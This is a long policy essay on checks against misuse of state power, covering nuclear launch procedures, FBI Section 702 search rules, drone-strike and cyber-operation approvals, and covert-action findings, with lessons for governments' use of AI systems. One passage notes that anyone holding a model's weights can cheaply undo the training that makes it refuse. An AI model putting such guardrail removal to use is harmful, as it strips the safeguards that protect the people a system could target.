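A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase containing prepared strike options and communications equipment. To launch, the president contacts a command centre, normally the one in the Pentagon, and proves his identity with a code from a plastic card. Officers there turn the decision into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which gives the plan, the launch time and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the missiles. They can send it within about a minute. Underground crews check the order's authentication codes against those in a safe, unlock the missiles and turn their keys together. The missiles can leave their silos two minutes after the order arrives. Submarines need about 15 minutes, and a launch reportedly takes four people on board.

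| Stage | Control | Whom or what it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| President calls the command centre | Identity code on the card | An impostor |
| Officers consider the order | Questions, and the duty to refuse an unlawful order | The president, if they refuse |
| Centre sends the message | Authentication and unlock codes | A crew acting without an order |
| Crews turn their keys | Two officers per crew, two crews per launch | One rogue officer or crew |
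| Warhead arms | Sensors that respond only to the forces of a real flight | An accident, or a thief without the missile |

Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and the missiles launch if any two crews turn their keys. Suppose, for illustration, that each officer would join an unauthorised launch with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The chance that both officers in a given crew would join is 1 in 10,000, and the chance that at least two of the five crews would is about 1 in 10 million, even assuming they had the codes. Now suppose a genuine order arrives and each officer refuses with probability 0.2. Both members of a crew comply 64% of the time, and at least two crews comply about 94% of the time. The rule makes a rogue launch extremely unlikely, but it gives officers who refuse a real order almost no power to stop it, because the missiles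 would launch even if three crews refused.

Requiring all ten officers to agree would block most such orders, but it would be just as likely to block a justified one during an attack. The officers underground would also have little basis for refusing, because the message does not include the president's reasons for sending it. Knight-Boyle concludes that only the senior officers at the command centre and the head of US Strategic Command would know enough to judge whether an order was lawful.

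### The president

The president does not need anyone's agreement to launch and does not have to consult advisers. Truman claimed this authority to keep generals from using the bomb, and the National Security Council made it formal policy in September 1948. Defenders of the policy now justify it mainly by the need for speed, since a president who learns of incoming missiles may have less than ten minutes to decide.

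That deadline doesn't apply if the president orders a strike when nobody is attacking. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers should respond to such an order by asking for more information. Colonel Kim did the same with the helicopters over Seoul, but a rule required Kim's clearance before they could fly, and no rule requires the head of Strategic Command to clear a nuclear strike. An American officer can rely only on the duty to disobey unlawful orders, and one who misjudges the law and disobeys a lawful order can face up to five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime. Greg Weaver, a former official on the Joint Staff, thinks a sudden, unprovoked launch is very unlikely. He sees much less protection against a president who becomes erratic during a war, when almost any strike is easier to justify.

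Senior officials have twice tried to add their own check on a president's nuclear launch orders. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behaviour as the Watergate scandal worsened, reportedly told military officials to come to him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a nuclear launch. In January 2021, after a crowd of President Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told officers involved in nuclear command to call him if they received a launch order. He also called his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States was not planning an attack.

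Milley later told Congress that he had not put himself in the chain of command, and that keeping informed was part of his job as the president's chief military adviser. But Knight-Boyle points out that subordinates had no obligation to follow either man's instructions, and that even if warned, he might have had no legal or practical way to stop the launch. She quotes the security scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, who say a safeguard is unreliable and constitutionally dangerous if it depends on military disobedience without clear legal backing. A general who can delay an insane order by private arrangement could also delay a sound one, and the public has no say in which he chooses. Neither president gave a launch order, so nobody knows whether the instructions would have worked.

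Reformers want to write the check into law. Betts and Waxman would require the defense secretary to certify that an order is valid and the attorney general to certify that it is legal, except when the country is under attack. A bill reintroduced in January 2025 would require Congress to approve any first use. Knight-Boyle doubts that such plans would work, because the president appoints the defense secretary, an unelected official's veto may be unconstitutional, and a second approver might be dead or out of reach in a crisis. The last objection is strong against a rule that covers retaliation but much weaker against one limited to first use, because the president usually has time to find a second person before striking first. Lawyers could still argue about when an attack has begun.

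### Warheads and software

Most coercive uses of AI, like the first use of nuclear weapons, have no deadline set by an enemy. The ministry official who wants forty politicians in custody by morning chose that deadline himself. The main argument for letting an American president order a nuclear launch alone, that missiles may land within minutes, does not apply to arrests. A government could therefore require a second person's consent for such uses, even when its leader orders them, without weakening its defences. Air defence and some cyber defence are harder cases because an attack may leave little time to respond.

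Wiesner's point about the code also applies directly to AI. If the office that uses an AI system also has the administrator password, the check on that system is no better than a code set to eight zeros. Keeping a guardrail-free model in separate custody would follow the same principle, and the Nike Hercules detachments suggest that separate custody need not be slow.

Warheads, however, are physical objects that inspectors can count. People have to move and guard each of the nearly four thousand in the United States' stockpile, yet the air force still lost track of six. Copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. A stolen model is also more useful to the thief than a locked bomb. A modern permissive action link can ruin a weapon when someone tampers with it, but Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that make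 up the trained system, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. They add that permissive action links restrain individuals and not the armed forces as a whole, but they still take the locks as evidence that a state can credibly lock some of its own weapons.

An even bigger difference may be that AI systems are used every day. Warheads have almost no routine uses, so any request to arm one attracts attention. A ministry's AI system might schedule fuel deliveries in the morning and find forty home addresses in the afternoon, and the logins would look the same. Strict controls on every login would soon lead to workarounds like the one at Minot, which is another reason to reserve strict controls for searches of citizens' files.

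Feaver told the Senate that engineers could have removed humans from the launch sequence decades ago, and that every generation of leaders had considered this foolhardy. An AI agent that turned the president's decision into a launch message would save about a minute at the command centre. It would also replace the only officers who know enough to ask why the president wants to launch.

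## What do the rules for searching surveillance databases show?

FBI staff search intelligence files every working day, so the rules for those searches are a better guide to rules for a ministry's AI system than the rules for warheads are. Between 2019 and 2024 the FBI and Congress added a series of obstacles to searches for Americans' communications, and the government has published yearly counts of those searches. Outsiders can therefore compare what people did before and after the changes, as in a rough natural experiment.

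### Americans in a foreign intelligence database

Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, the government normally needs approval for each target from a judge on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, who must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The chief justice picks the court's eleven members from among federal judges. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, removes the need for individual approval when the targets are foreigners outside the United States. Instead, the court approves general procedures once a year, and intelligence staff choose the targets and compel American communications companies to hand over the messages. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) reported about 350,000 targets for 2025 in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

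Americans cannot be targets, but the collection includes their messages with foreign targets. Staff at four agencies, including the FBI, can search it for an American's name, phone number or email address. The government calls this a US person query, while critics call it a backdoor search because the government would need a court order to intercept the same American's messages directly. The person running the search must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and keep the search narrow.

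For several years auditors found few problems. From about 2016, lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division, who check the FBI's searches, found increasing numbers of improper ones, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). In 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's search procedures, as staff applied them, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches.

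The violations continued. In 2020 and 2021 the department reported that FBI staff had searched, without adequate grounds, for people arrested during the summer 2020 protests, suspects in the Capitol attack, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

Some of these searches look political, but many violations came from how the software worked. The FBI's systems included Section 702 data in searches unless the user opted out, because their designers did not want anyone to miss a threat. An agent looking someone up in several databases at once could therefore search foreign intelligence intercepts without knowing it. A "batch job" tool let staff search thousands of names under one justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations.

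Two early rules did little to help. From 2019 the FBI required users to give a written reason before reading the results of a search for an American, but they could pick a stock reason from a menu. The court later doubted that a menu choice amounted to a statement of facts. From 2018 Congress also required a court order before agents read the results of certain searches that sought only evidence of a crime. The FBI never applied for one, although the department reported several violations. When the FBI reported no crime-only searches for Americans over three months, the court said this "strains credulity".

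### The new obstacles and the yearly counts

The FBI made most of its changes in 2021 and 2022, under pressure from the court and the Justice Department's leaders.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June–August 2021 | Searches leave out Section 702 data unless the user opts in |
| June 2021 | An FBI lawyer must approve batches of 100 or more searches (all batches from 2023) |
| Autumn 2021 | The user must write out the facts that justify a search for an American |
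| March 2022 | The deputy director must approve searches for politicians, candidates, political organisations and journalists; an FBI lawyer must approve those for religious groups |
| June 2023 | Staff who repeatedly make negligent searches can lose access |
| April 2024 | A supervisor or lawyer must approve every search for an American, except when lives are at risk |

The official counts run from December to November. They count each search term once, however often staff used it.

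| Year to November | FBI searches for Americans | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | +248% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | −96% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

The searches that remained were also more often lawful. The FBI's internal auditors sampled 2,159 searches from the year to March 2021 and found that 82% met the legal standard. In a sample of 558 searches from July 2021 to March 2022, after the default had changed, 96% met it. Both samples included searches of other intelligence data as well as Section 702 data. The National Security Division's reviews found that the share of searches failing the standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022 and less than 1% in the year to April 2025.

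In that last year the division's lawyers checked all 9,089 searches, including repeats, that the FBI had labelled as searches for Americans. They found that 127 broke a rule, including 68 that failed the legal standard. Of the 68, 37 involved typing errors, 13 were too broad, and 18 lacked enough supporting facts.

Between 2021 and 2022, the number of searches fell to about a twenty-fifth of its earlier level, while the share that were improper fell to about a third. The reviewed samples may not represent all searches, but the gap between these declines is so wide that most of the drop in improper searches must have come from people running fewer searches.

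### Why the numbers fell

A change in how the FBI counts searches explains very little of this fall. The FBI used to include repeated searches, which gave totals of up to 3.4 million for 2021 and about 200,000 for 2022, according to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*. Counted that way, searches fell by 94% instead of 96%.

The choice of starting year matters more, because one investigation, into foreign hackers attacking American infrastructure, accounted for most of the increase in 2021. Searches fell 86% from 2020 to 2022. The FBI also counts every search in a batch as a search for an American if one of the names is American, so a batch with one American and 49 foreigners adds 50 to the total. Running fewer batches therefore makes the fall in searches for Americans look bigger than it was.

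Even so, the new default seems to have had a very large effect. The surveillance court compared the three months after the change with three months earlier in 2021 and saw a "precipitous decline" in searches. It concluded that the only apparent explanation was the new opt-in requirement. Lawyer approval for large batches began the same summer and probably contributed, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General did not try to separate the effects. But many of the searches that disappeared were unintended, so the default protected Americans from them without denying agents anything they wanted.

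Later falls in the number of searches are harder to explain, because by then users were choosing to include the data. Staff had to write a justification, fill in a long approval form and answer auditors' questions, often for a search that found nothing. Some had heard colleagues call the penalties for improper searches "FISA jail", after the Act's initials, or say that the "juice is not worth the squeeze". None of the interviewees who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves, and neither the FBI nor its overseers have studied the causes. In September 2023 the FBI also cut off one of its search systems from Section 702 data, which may have reduced the number further.

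The other three agencies can serve as a comparison because the 2024 approval rule applied only to the FBI. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of American search terms at the National Security Agency (NSA), the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center rose from 3,755 to 7,845, while the FBI's fell by 90%. A government-wide drop in reasons to search for Americans is therefore an unlikely explanation for the FBI's decrease. Few of the FBI's searches could have moved to these agencies, because their increase of 4,090 equals only 8% of the FBI's decrease. The comparison is rough, since the three agencies focus on foreign matters and the NSA counts approved terms, including some that nobody uses.

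### The filter that nobody counted

Searches may have moved to another tool, a filter in the FBI's main system. Users could open a foreign target's messages, pick a person from a list of the target's correspondents and read what the two had exchanged. The FBI did not count this as searching, so the software did not require approval or a reason when the correspondent was American, and it kept no record. The National Security Division learned of the filter in August 2024 and had the FBI switch it off in early 2025, then allowed it back once the software treated each use as a search.

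The division's lawyers thought that most uses of the filter had probably met the legal standard, because it narrowed a search that was usually already lawful. Just Security objects that nobody can know this without records, and that the true totals for 2024 and 2025 are also unknown. The objection is fair for the recent figures but weak for the drop in 2021–22, because a filter that works only within one target's correspondence is a poor substitute for running thousands of names in a batch. The filter could have replaced some of the ordinary searches that disappeared in 2024, when every ordinary search for an American began to require approval and the filter still did not.

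Other tools had the same problem. On 17 March 2026, the surveillance court objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approvals, reasons and records, according to press accounts summarised in IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* reports that the CIA and the NSA had used such filters too. Eight days after the ruling, the government issued a fact sheet, *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), that put the FBI's compliance at 98.9%. That figure covers only searches the FBI had identified as searches for Americans.

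The law gave the government until 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary of it. The ruling was still secret in late October, when two senators demanded its release. The privacy group EPIC has sued to obtain it. The delay leaves Congress to judge the rules by a compliance rate that omits the searches the court complained about.

### Asking the deputy director

Unlike the default, the requirement for senior approval let an official refuse a search that an agent wanted. Paul Abbate, the FBI's deputy director until January 2025, told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that he had read each sensitive request in detail and considered whether the FBI could get the information less intrusively. He sent some back for narrowing and turned down several. Another witness remembered two or three refusals. The FBI keeps approved requests but does not track refused ones, so nobody can check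 how many were refused or what the agents had asked for.

Some requests were pending for weeks or months. In the year to April 2025, staff labelled 1,075 searches as sensitive. Reviewers found none that failed the legal standard, but nine that lacked the proper approval. In seven of the nine, which concerned the media, an FBI lawyer signed the form without reminding the user that the deputy director also had to sign.

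Congress tried to keep politics out of these approvals through the 2024 law, which bars political appointees from approving sensitive searches or batches. But the FBI's personnel division says the director is the bureau's only political appointee. Dan Bongino, a conservative broadcaster who became deputy director in March 2025, could approve the searches because he held the post as a career executive, though he had never been a career FBI employee. One witness said he seemed at first to review them much as Abbate had. Still, a ban based on job classification does not prevent a leader from choosing an approver for loyalty.

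### The 2024 law and the lapse of 2026

The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which Congress passed in April 2024, renewed Section 702 for two years. It wrote into law most of the FBI's existing practices, including the opt-in default, written reasons, and approval for batch searches and sensitive searches. It also newly required approval for every search for an American and a Justice Department audit of each one within 180 days. The act banned most searches that seek only evidence of a crime. The FBI's software now blocks users who select that purpose, and National Security Division witnesses said the ban had effectively eliminated improper searches of this kind. The earlier requirement for a court order had relied on agents to apply for one, and no agent had done so.

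Congress did not require a judge's approval. An amendment to require it failed in the House by a single vote. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, argues that requiring a separate warrant for information the government has already lawfully collected would be a mistake, as reported in KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026). Just Security argues that a judge is the only truly independent approver. With a judge deciding, agents would also have less reason to be overly cautious, because the worst outcome of a weak application would be a refusal.

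The fall in searches has made the proposal more practical. Just Security estimates that if agents could first check whether an American had been in touch with a target, there would be 62% to 98% fewer warrant applications than searches. For the 7,413 searches in 2025, that would mean roughly 150 to 2,800 applications. The surveillance court issued 278 individual orders that year, so the extra work could be modest or could overwhelm its present staff.

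The dispute resumed when the authority came up for renewal in April 2026. Congress first passed a short extension, to 30 April. On 29 April the House approved a three-year renewal with more internal checks and no warrant requirement, but attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency. The Senate sent back a 45-day extension, which the House passed the next day, and on 5 June senators voted against taking up the longer bill. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218. *Key US surveillance law expires after Congress fails to agree on extension* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that most Democrats and 19 Republicans voted against it in a dispute over President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a housing official without intelligence experience, as acting intelligence chief.

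Section 702 lapsed the next day, but the surveillance continued. The court's March order allows it until 17 March 2027, and the new intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The expiry date has so far put little pressure on the collecting agencies, although such dates are supposed to force the executive to bargain with Congress.

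Some of the internal checks have also weakened. The legal duty to audit every FBI search for an American was due to end by 20 April 2026. The FBI's internal audit office, which the attorney general created in 2020, has never had a full staff. In 2025 the FBI abolished the office's senior leadership post and began to fold the office into another division. PCLOB, the federal privacy oversight board, judged in 2026 that the 2024 reforms had helped so far but that it was too early to evaluate them fully.

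### Going round the court

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the White House bypassed the surveillance court. In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept, without court orders, international calls and emails of people in the United States if it suspected a link to al-Qaeda. The NSA also gathered phone and internet records in bulk. The 1978 Act made surveillance outside its terms a crime, but John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, advised that the president's constitutional powers overrode it. The White House did not tell Yoo's superior about the programme. For years, the presiding judge was the only member of the surveillance court who knew about it.

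Under the programme's own approval rule, Bush renewed it about every 45 days, and each time the attorney general certified that it was lawful. By March 2004 new officials at the Justice Department had found serious flaws in Yoo's reasoning. Attorney General John Ashcroft was in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to sign. Two White House officials, one of them Bush's counsel Alberto Gonzales, went to Ashcroft's bedside to ask for his signature, but he also refused. Bush renewed the programme the next day with Gonzales's signature instead. Comey and others, including the FBI director, Robert Mueller, then prepared to resign, and Bush agreed to change parts of the programme, but the warrantless interception continued.

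The public learned of it through leaks. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer who worked on applications to the surveillance court, noticed that some of them went directly from the attorney general to the presiding judge, which was unusual. In 2004 he called The New York Times from a pay phone. Its reporters, James Risen and Eric Lichtblau, also had other sources. The administration asked the paper not to publish the story, and the paper held it for about a year before printing it in December 2005, more than four years after the programme began.

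In January 2007 the administration placed the interception under orders from the surveillance court. The next year Congress passed Section 702, which gave much of the interception a legal basis. Congress also protected companies from lawsuits over their help. FBI agents searched Tamm's home during a leak investigation that the government later dropped, and nobody faced prosecution for running the programme.

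An opt-in default changes the behaviour of people who don't much care whether a particular search happens, which probably describes most of the FBI's users. It would have made no difference in 2001, because Bush wanted the surveillance, controlled who knew about it and could find someone else to sign. The signature rule still helped, because it obliged the White House to ask Comey, and his refusal prompted other senior officials to threaten to resign together. Their threat led to changes to the programme, but this took two and a half years and a group of people willing to give up their jobs.

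In the ministry, hiding citizens' files by default would keep a logistics clerk from opening them by accident, and an approver might refuse a curious officer's request. But a minister determined to find the forty politicians could have a technician build a second search tool that the rules don't cover, and the official log of AI use would show nothing unusual.

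## What do approval rules for strikes, cyber operations and covert action show?

A court and Congress backed the FBI's search rules. Presidents, however, have written the approval rules for drone strikes and military cyber operations themselves, mostly in secret, and their successors have rewritten them. Approval for covert action worked in much the same way until Congress put the rules into law.

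### From nomination to strike

Since 2002 the United States has used drones to kill suspected terrorists outside its declared wars, in countries such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia. In May 2013 President Obama adopted written rules for these attacks, *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013). The rules did not apply in "areas of active hostilities" such as Afghanistan, where commanders had more freedom.

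An agency first needed the president's approval for an operational plan, which set out its objectives, its legal basis, the aircraft it might use and how long the authority would last. It could then propose to kill a particular person:

1. The agency nominated the person after its chief lawyer had confirmed that the target was lawful. The file had to mention gaps in the intelligence and any reports that contradicted the case.
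2. The National Counterterrorism Center, which analyses intelligence and does not carry out strikes, wrote its own assessment.
3. The legal adviser to the White House's national security staff reviewed the case with the agency's lawyers and consulted the Justice Department.
4. The deputy heads of eight departments and agencies discussed whether the person posed a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, whether something short of killing would work, and how a strike would affect foreign relations.
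5. The heads themselves, known as principals, then took positions. If they all agreed, the head of the nominating agency could approve the killing after informing the president. If they disagreed, or if the target was American, the president decided.

Even then, the agency could strike only with "near certainty" that the target was present and that no noncombatant would be hurt. It also had to judge that capture was not feasible, that the local government could not or would not deal with the threat, and that no other reasonable option existed. It had to notify members of Congress and send the White House a written report within 48 hours.

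Under this procedure, a dissent sent the decision to the president rather than stopping the strike. An earlier process had stricter formal rules. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* summarises a leaked study of strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, which describes seven decision-makers, including the president, any one of whom could halt an operation.

The 2013 guidance also allowed exceptions. An agency could ask the president to vary the rules for a "fleeting opportunity". The guidance did not limit the president's constitutional powers or give anyone a right to sue, so although it restrained the agencies, Obama could depart from it whenever he chose.

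### Four sets of rules in twelve years

In March 2017 President Trump exempted parts of Somalia from the 2013 guidance, without changing it, by declaring them an area of active hostilities. Later that year he replaced the guidance with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017).

Under the new rules, agencies no longer had to bring each target's name to the White House. They proposed "operating principles", which could cover a whole campaign and set how junior an official could approve strikes. The president still had to approve some proposals, such as those to target a new group. The threat test now applied to the terrorist group rather than to each person in it. Strikes still required near certainty that noncombatants would not be harmed, but agencies could propose exceptions.

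President Biden suspended this delegation on his first day in office, again without announcing it. In October 2022, he replaced it with the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*. The memorandum required the president's approval for each named target, and a variance approved by him for any other lethal strike.

| Rules | Who approves a named target | First written report | Public text |
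|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Agency head if all principals agree, otherwise the president | Within 48 hours | 2016, redacted |
| 2017 | Whoever the operating principles name | Within 14 days of the end of an operation or campaign | 2021, redacted |
| 2022 | The president | Within 48 hours | 2023, redacted |
| 2025 | As in 2017 | As in 2017 | The 2017 text |

Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum on 30 January 2025, ten days after returning to office, and restored his own 2017 rules. The date appears in the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), which went to Congress a year later. The public learned of the change in February 2025, when unnamed officials described it to CBS News and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reposted the story with the word "Correct". Already having a finished text presumably helped the White House act quickly.

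The argument for the change was that it would speed up strikes. An official quoted in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) said military leaders thought the White House had been too involved, which slowed strikes on targets that might soon move. A senior defence official told CBS News that the streamlined process could weaken terrorist groups faster but raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths.

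Military lawyers check the intelligence behind planned strikes. In February 2025 the administration also dismissed the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force. Hegseth said this was to ensure there were no "roadblocks to orders given by a commander-in-chief".

A president can also widen the category of permitted targets. Even a careful procedure for killing terrorists offers little protection if the president can decide who counts as one. Since September 2025 the American military has attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it says belong to drug traffickers, whom the administration had designated as terrorists. Turse (2026), a fierce critic of the strikes, reports in *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia* that about 60 attacks had killed nearly 200 people by May 2026. The White House justifies the strikes on the grounds of self-defence and the president's constitutional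 powers, but many legal experts and members of Congress from both parties consider them illegal.

### Counting strikes

The figures for Somalia are the most useful because American strikes there continued under every version of the rules. The yearly averages below are calculated from totals that Turse cites from New America, a Washington think tank.

| President | Approval of strikes | Strikes in Somalia | Average per year |
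|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2009–17 | High-level | 48 | 6 |
| Trump, 2017–21 | Mostly delegated | 219 | 55 |
| Biden, 2021–25 | White House | 51 | 13 |
| Trump, January 2025 to May 2026 | Mostly delegated | at least 190 | about 140 |

The pace of strikes rose when presidents delegated approval, fell when Biden took it back, and rose again when Trump restored the delegation. The rules may not explain these changes, since the president also changed each time, and a president who wants more strikes has reason both to loosen the rules and to order more. The first strike of 2025 came on 1 February, according to the Combating Terrorism Center, two days after Trump dropped Biden's rules. Trump announced that he had ordered it himself, so Biden's rules would not have prevented it.

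The war had also changed. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) counts 132 strikes in 2025. At least 77 hit the local branch of Islamic State while troops from the Puntland region were attacking it on the ground, and another 54 hit al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's East African branch. The ground offensive explains only part of the surge. The strikes on al-Shabaab alone outnumber the 48 that the same outlet counts against all groups in Biden's four years. The offensive had largely ended by July 2026, but American forces had already carried out at least 74 more strikes that year.

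People who took part in the campaigns also say the rules mattered. A drone pilot and analyst who served in Somalia under the looser approach told Turse that giving ground commanders authority to strike "had a big effect". A spokeswoman for Africa Command, which runs the campaign, tied the increase in 2025 to the new directive, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing Strikes In Somalia* (2026). The same article quotes David Sterman of New America, who saw both pressure from the White House to escalate and less scrutiny of individual strikes. Sterman's explanation seems the best one. The strict rules probably kept the number of strikes down, but nobody can separate their effect from the wishes of the presidents who chose them.

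The totals are also approximate. New America's *A Guide to Trump's Second-Term Military Strikes and Actions* (2026) puts the 2025 total at 126, six fewer than Long War Journal. The uncertainty is greater in Yemen, because American officials deny reported drone strikes on al-Qaeda (Sterman, *Is the U.S. Conducting Air Strikes Against Al Qaeda in Yemen?*, 2026).

### Counting the dead

The number of strikes doesn't show whether the rules protected civilians, since more strikes need not mean more deaths per strike. The most careful study of that question covers Pakistan. In *Double Standards*, Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021) used records from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism to look for a sudden drop in civilian deaths when officials began to demand near certainty. They estimate that the standard prevented about 12 deaths a month.

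The raw figures show a large drop in civilian deaths per strike. Before July 2011, 263 strikes killed about 607 civilians, or 2.3 per strike. Afterwards, 167 strikes killed about 90, or 0.5 per strike. Fewer strikes therefore cannot account for the whole fall in total civilian deaths.

But the drop came 22 months before Obama signed the written guidance. Raman and colleagues chose July 2011 partly because officials told them the stricter standard was already spreading, and partly because a statistical search found a break in the data around that date. Such a search tends to pick a date with a big drop, whatever caused it. The estimate also weakens with different methods. Under the most cautious one, with four years of data on each side, the estimated drop is about nine deaths a month and could plausibly be due to chance. Better technology, more careful militants or a shortage of important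 targets might explain some of the change. If the standard did save lives, it started doing so while it was still an instruction that officials took seriously, before it became a formal document.

Officials can also reach near certainty on the basis of wrong intelligence. In January 2015 a strike on an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghan border killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. Officials had not known they were there.

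The looser rules also led to errors. In April 2018 an American strike in Somalia killed 22-year-old Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter as they fled a first missile. According to Turse, military investigators found that the team considered itself inexperienced but concluded that the strike had complied with the rules. When a government loosens its rules, its investigators may find fewer violations even if its forces kill more civilians.

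Official casualty figures are of limited help. The Obama administration acknowledged one noncombatant death from 53 strikes outside war zones in 2016, while Purkiss (2017) reported that the Bureau had counted four to six civilian deaths from 49 strikes. Africa Command acknowledged no civilian casualties in Somalia for 2019, but The Intercept (2020) revealed that the command's internal documents tracked allegations of at least 18 dead or wounded in the first half of that year. In spring 2025 the command stopped publishing casualty estimates, saying that the new administration was still settling its policy. Shortly after loosening the rules, the government therefore withdrew the figures that outsiders would need to judge the new rules.

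### Who approves a cyberattack?

In October 2012, Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), which governed operations meant to disrupt or damage computers, or equipment that computers control. The directive was top secret, but the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked it in 2013. Operations likely to have "significant consequences" needed the president's specific approval. Such consequences included deaths, serious damage to property, retaliation against the United States, and serious harm to its economy or foreign policy. An interagency group reviewed proposals before they went to the deputies and principals. The defense secretary could act without this review in some emergencies, when an attack was under way or imminent.

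The discussion had a practical purpose, because a cyberattack on a server can end an intelligence agency's access to it, and the server may be in a friendly country. In 2016, when the Pentagon wanted to wipe out Islamic State's propaganda sites, officials argued for weeks over whether to warn the allied countries where the servers were located. Ash Carter, then defense secretary, later complained that intelligence agencies had tended to delay or block useful operations to protect their own collection. But he also thought that Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, had produced few effective weapons, a problem that faster approval would not have fixed.

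In August 2018 Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). Officials describe it as letting the president delegate defined powers to the defense secretary, so that the military can carry out time-sensitive operations without seeking White House approval for each one. John Bolton, the national security adviser, said the government's hands were no longer tied. The administration kept the text from Congress until a law passed in late 2019 required the White House to hand it over. Biden's officials reviewed the memorandum in 2022 but reportedly left most of the delegation in place, so a change of president does not always restore the stricter rules.

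Nobody publishes a count of cyber operations like the one for strikes in Somalia, so the public evidence is a handful of cases and remarks by officials. During the November 2018 midterm elections, Cyber Command cut the internet access of a Russian company known for online propaganda. General Paul Nakasone, who led Cyber Command, told the Senate in 2021 that the command had conducted more than two dozen operations against foreign threats to the 2020 election.

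This suggests a faster tempo, but there is no comparable figure for the years under PPD-20. Cyber Command also became a full combatant command in May 2018, the same month its 133 planned teams reached full strength, so it would probably have done more under either set of rules. The record supports the complaint that interagency approval was slow, but it doesn't show how many of the delayed operations were worth carrying out.

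### A signature for covert action

Covert action is activity intended to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. For example, the CIA might fund a rebel army or sabotage a factory. American law now requires the president to approve each covert action in a written "finding", which must explain that the action serves identifiable foreign policy aims and is important to national security. The law, 50 U.S.C. 3093, bars findings that approve an action after the fact or authorise a violation of the Constitution or any statute. It also prohibits covert action intended to influence politics, public opinion or the media inside the United States.

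The president must normally report the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the covert action starts. The committees cannot veto the action, but they can object in private, and Congress can cut off funding. In an emergency, the president can approve the action first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours. The statute applies this limit to the written finding, not to the notice to Congress, as Patell and Guest have it.

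The same law offers three ways to narrow or delay the notice, as Patell and Guest explain:

- In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of both parties in each chamber and on each intelligence committee.
- The president may give no advance notice, and instead inform the committees later "in a timely fashion", with reasons for the delay.
- After 180 days the president may keep the restriction to the Gang of Eight by stating that the extraordinary circumstances continue.

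The third exception allows the limits to last indefinitely. The second sets no deadline in days, and that gap has a history.

### Iran–Contra

In the 1980s President Reagan's staff ran two secret operations that together became the Iran–Contra affair. They sold weapons to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon, and supported the Contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. Weaker versions of today's rules were already in force. A president had to approve CIA covert action through a finding, which did not have to be in writing, and had to tell the intelligence committees in advance or "in a timely fashion".

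In November 1985 the CIA helped move missiles to Iran without a presidential finding. Its deputy director, John McMahon, insisted on one when he learned of this. In December Reagan signed a finding that was meant to approve the shipment retroactively. The secretaries of state and defense both opposed the sales, but in January 1986 Reagan signed another finding for further shipments and ordered the CIA not to tell Congress. The intelligence committees found out ten months later, after a Lebanese magazine exposed the dealings. A Justice Department lawyer then argued that the legal requirement for "timely" notice left the president almost complete discretion over when to report.

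Officials moved support for the Contras to an office that the rules did not clearly cover. Congress had barred the CIA, the Pentagon and other intelligence agencies from funding the rebels. Oliver North, an officer on the National Security Council staff, ran the support from the council instead, using money from foreign governments, private donors and the Iranian arms sales. His defenders argued that the ban did not apply because the council was not an intelligence agency.

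The finding requirement therefore didn't stop the arms sales, but it did force officials to put the president's approval in writing. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, later destroyed the retroactive finding, and North shredded files. Both men also deleted messages from the White House's internal email system, but investigators recovered many of them from backup tapes that the two men did not control.

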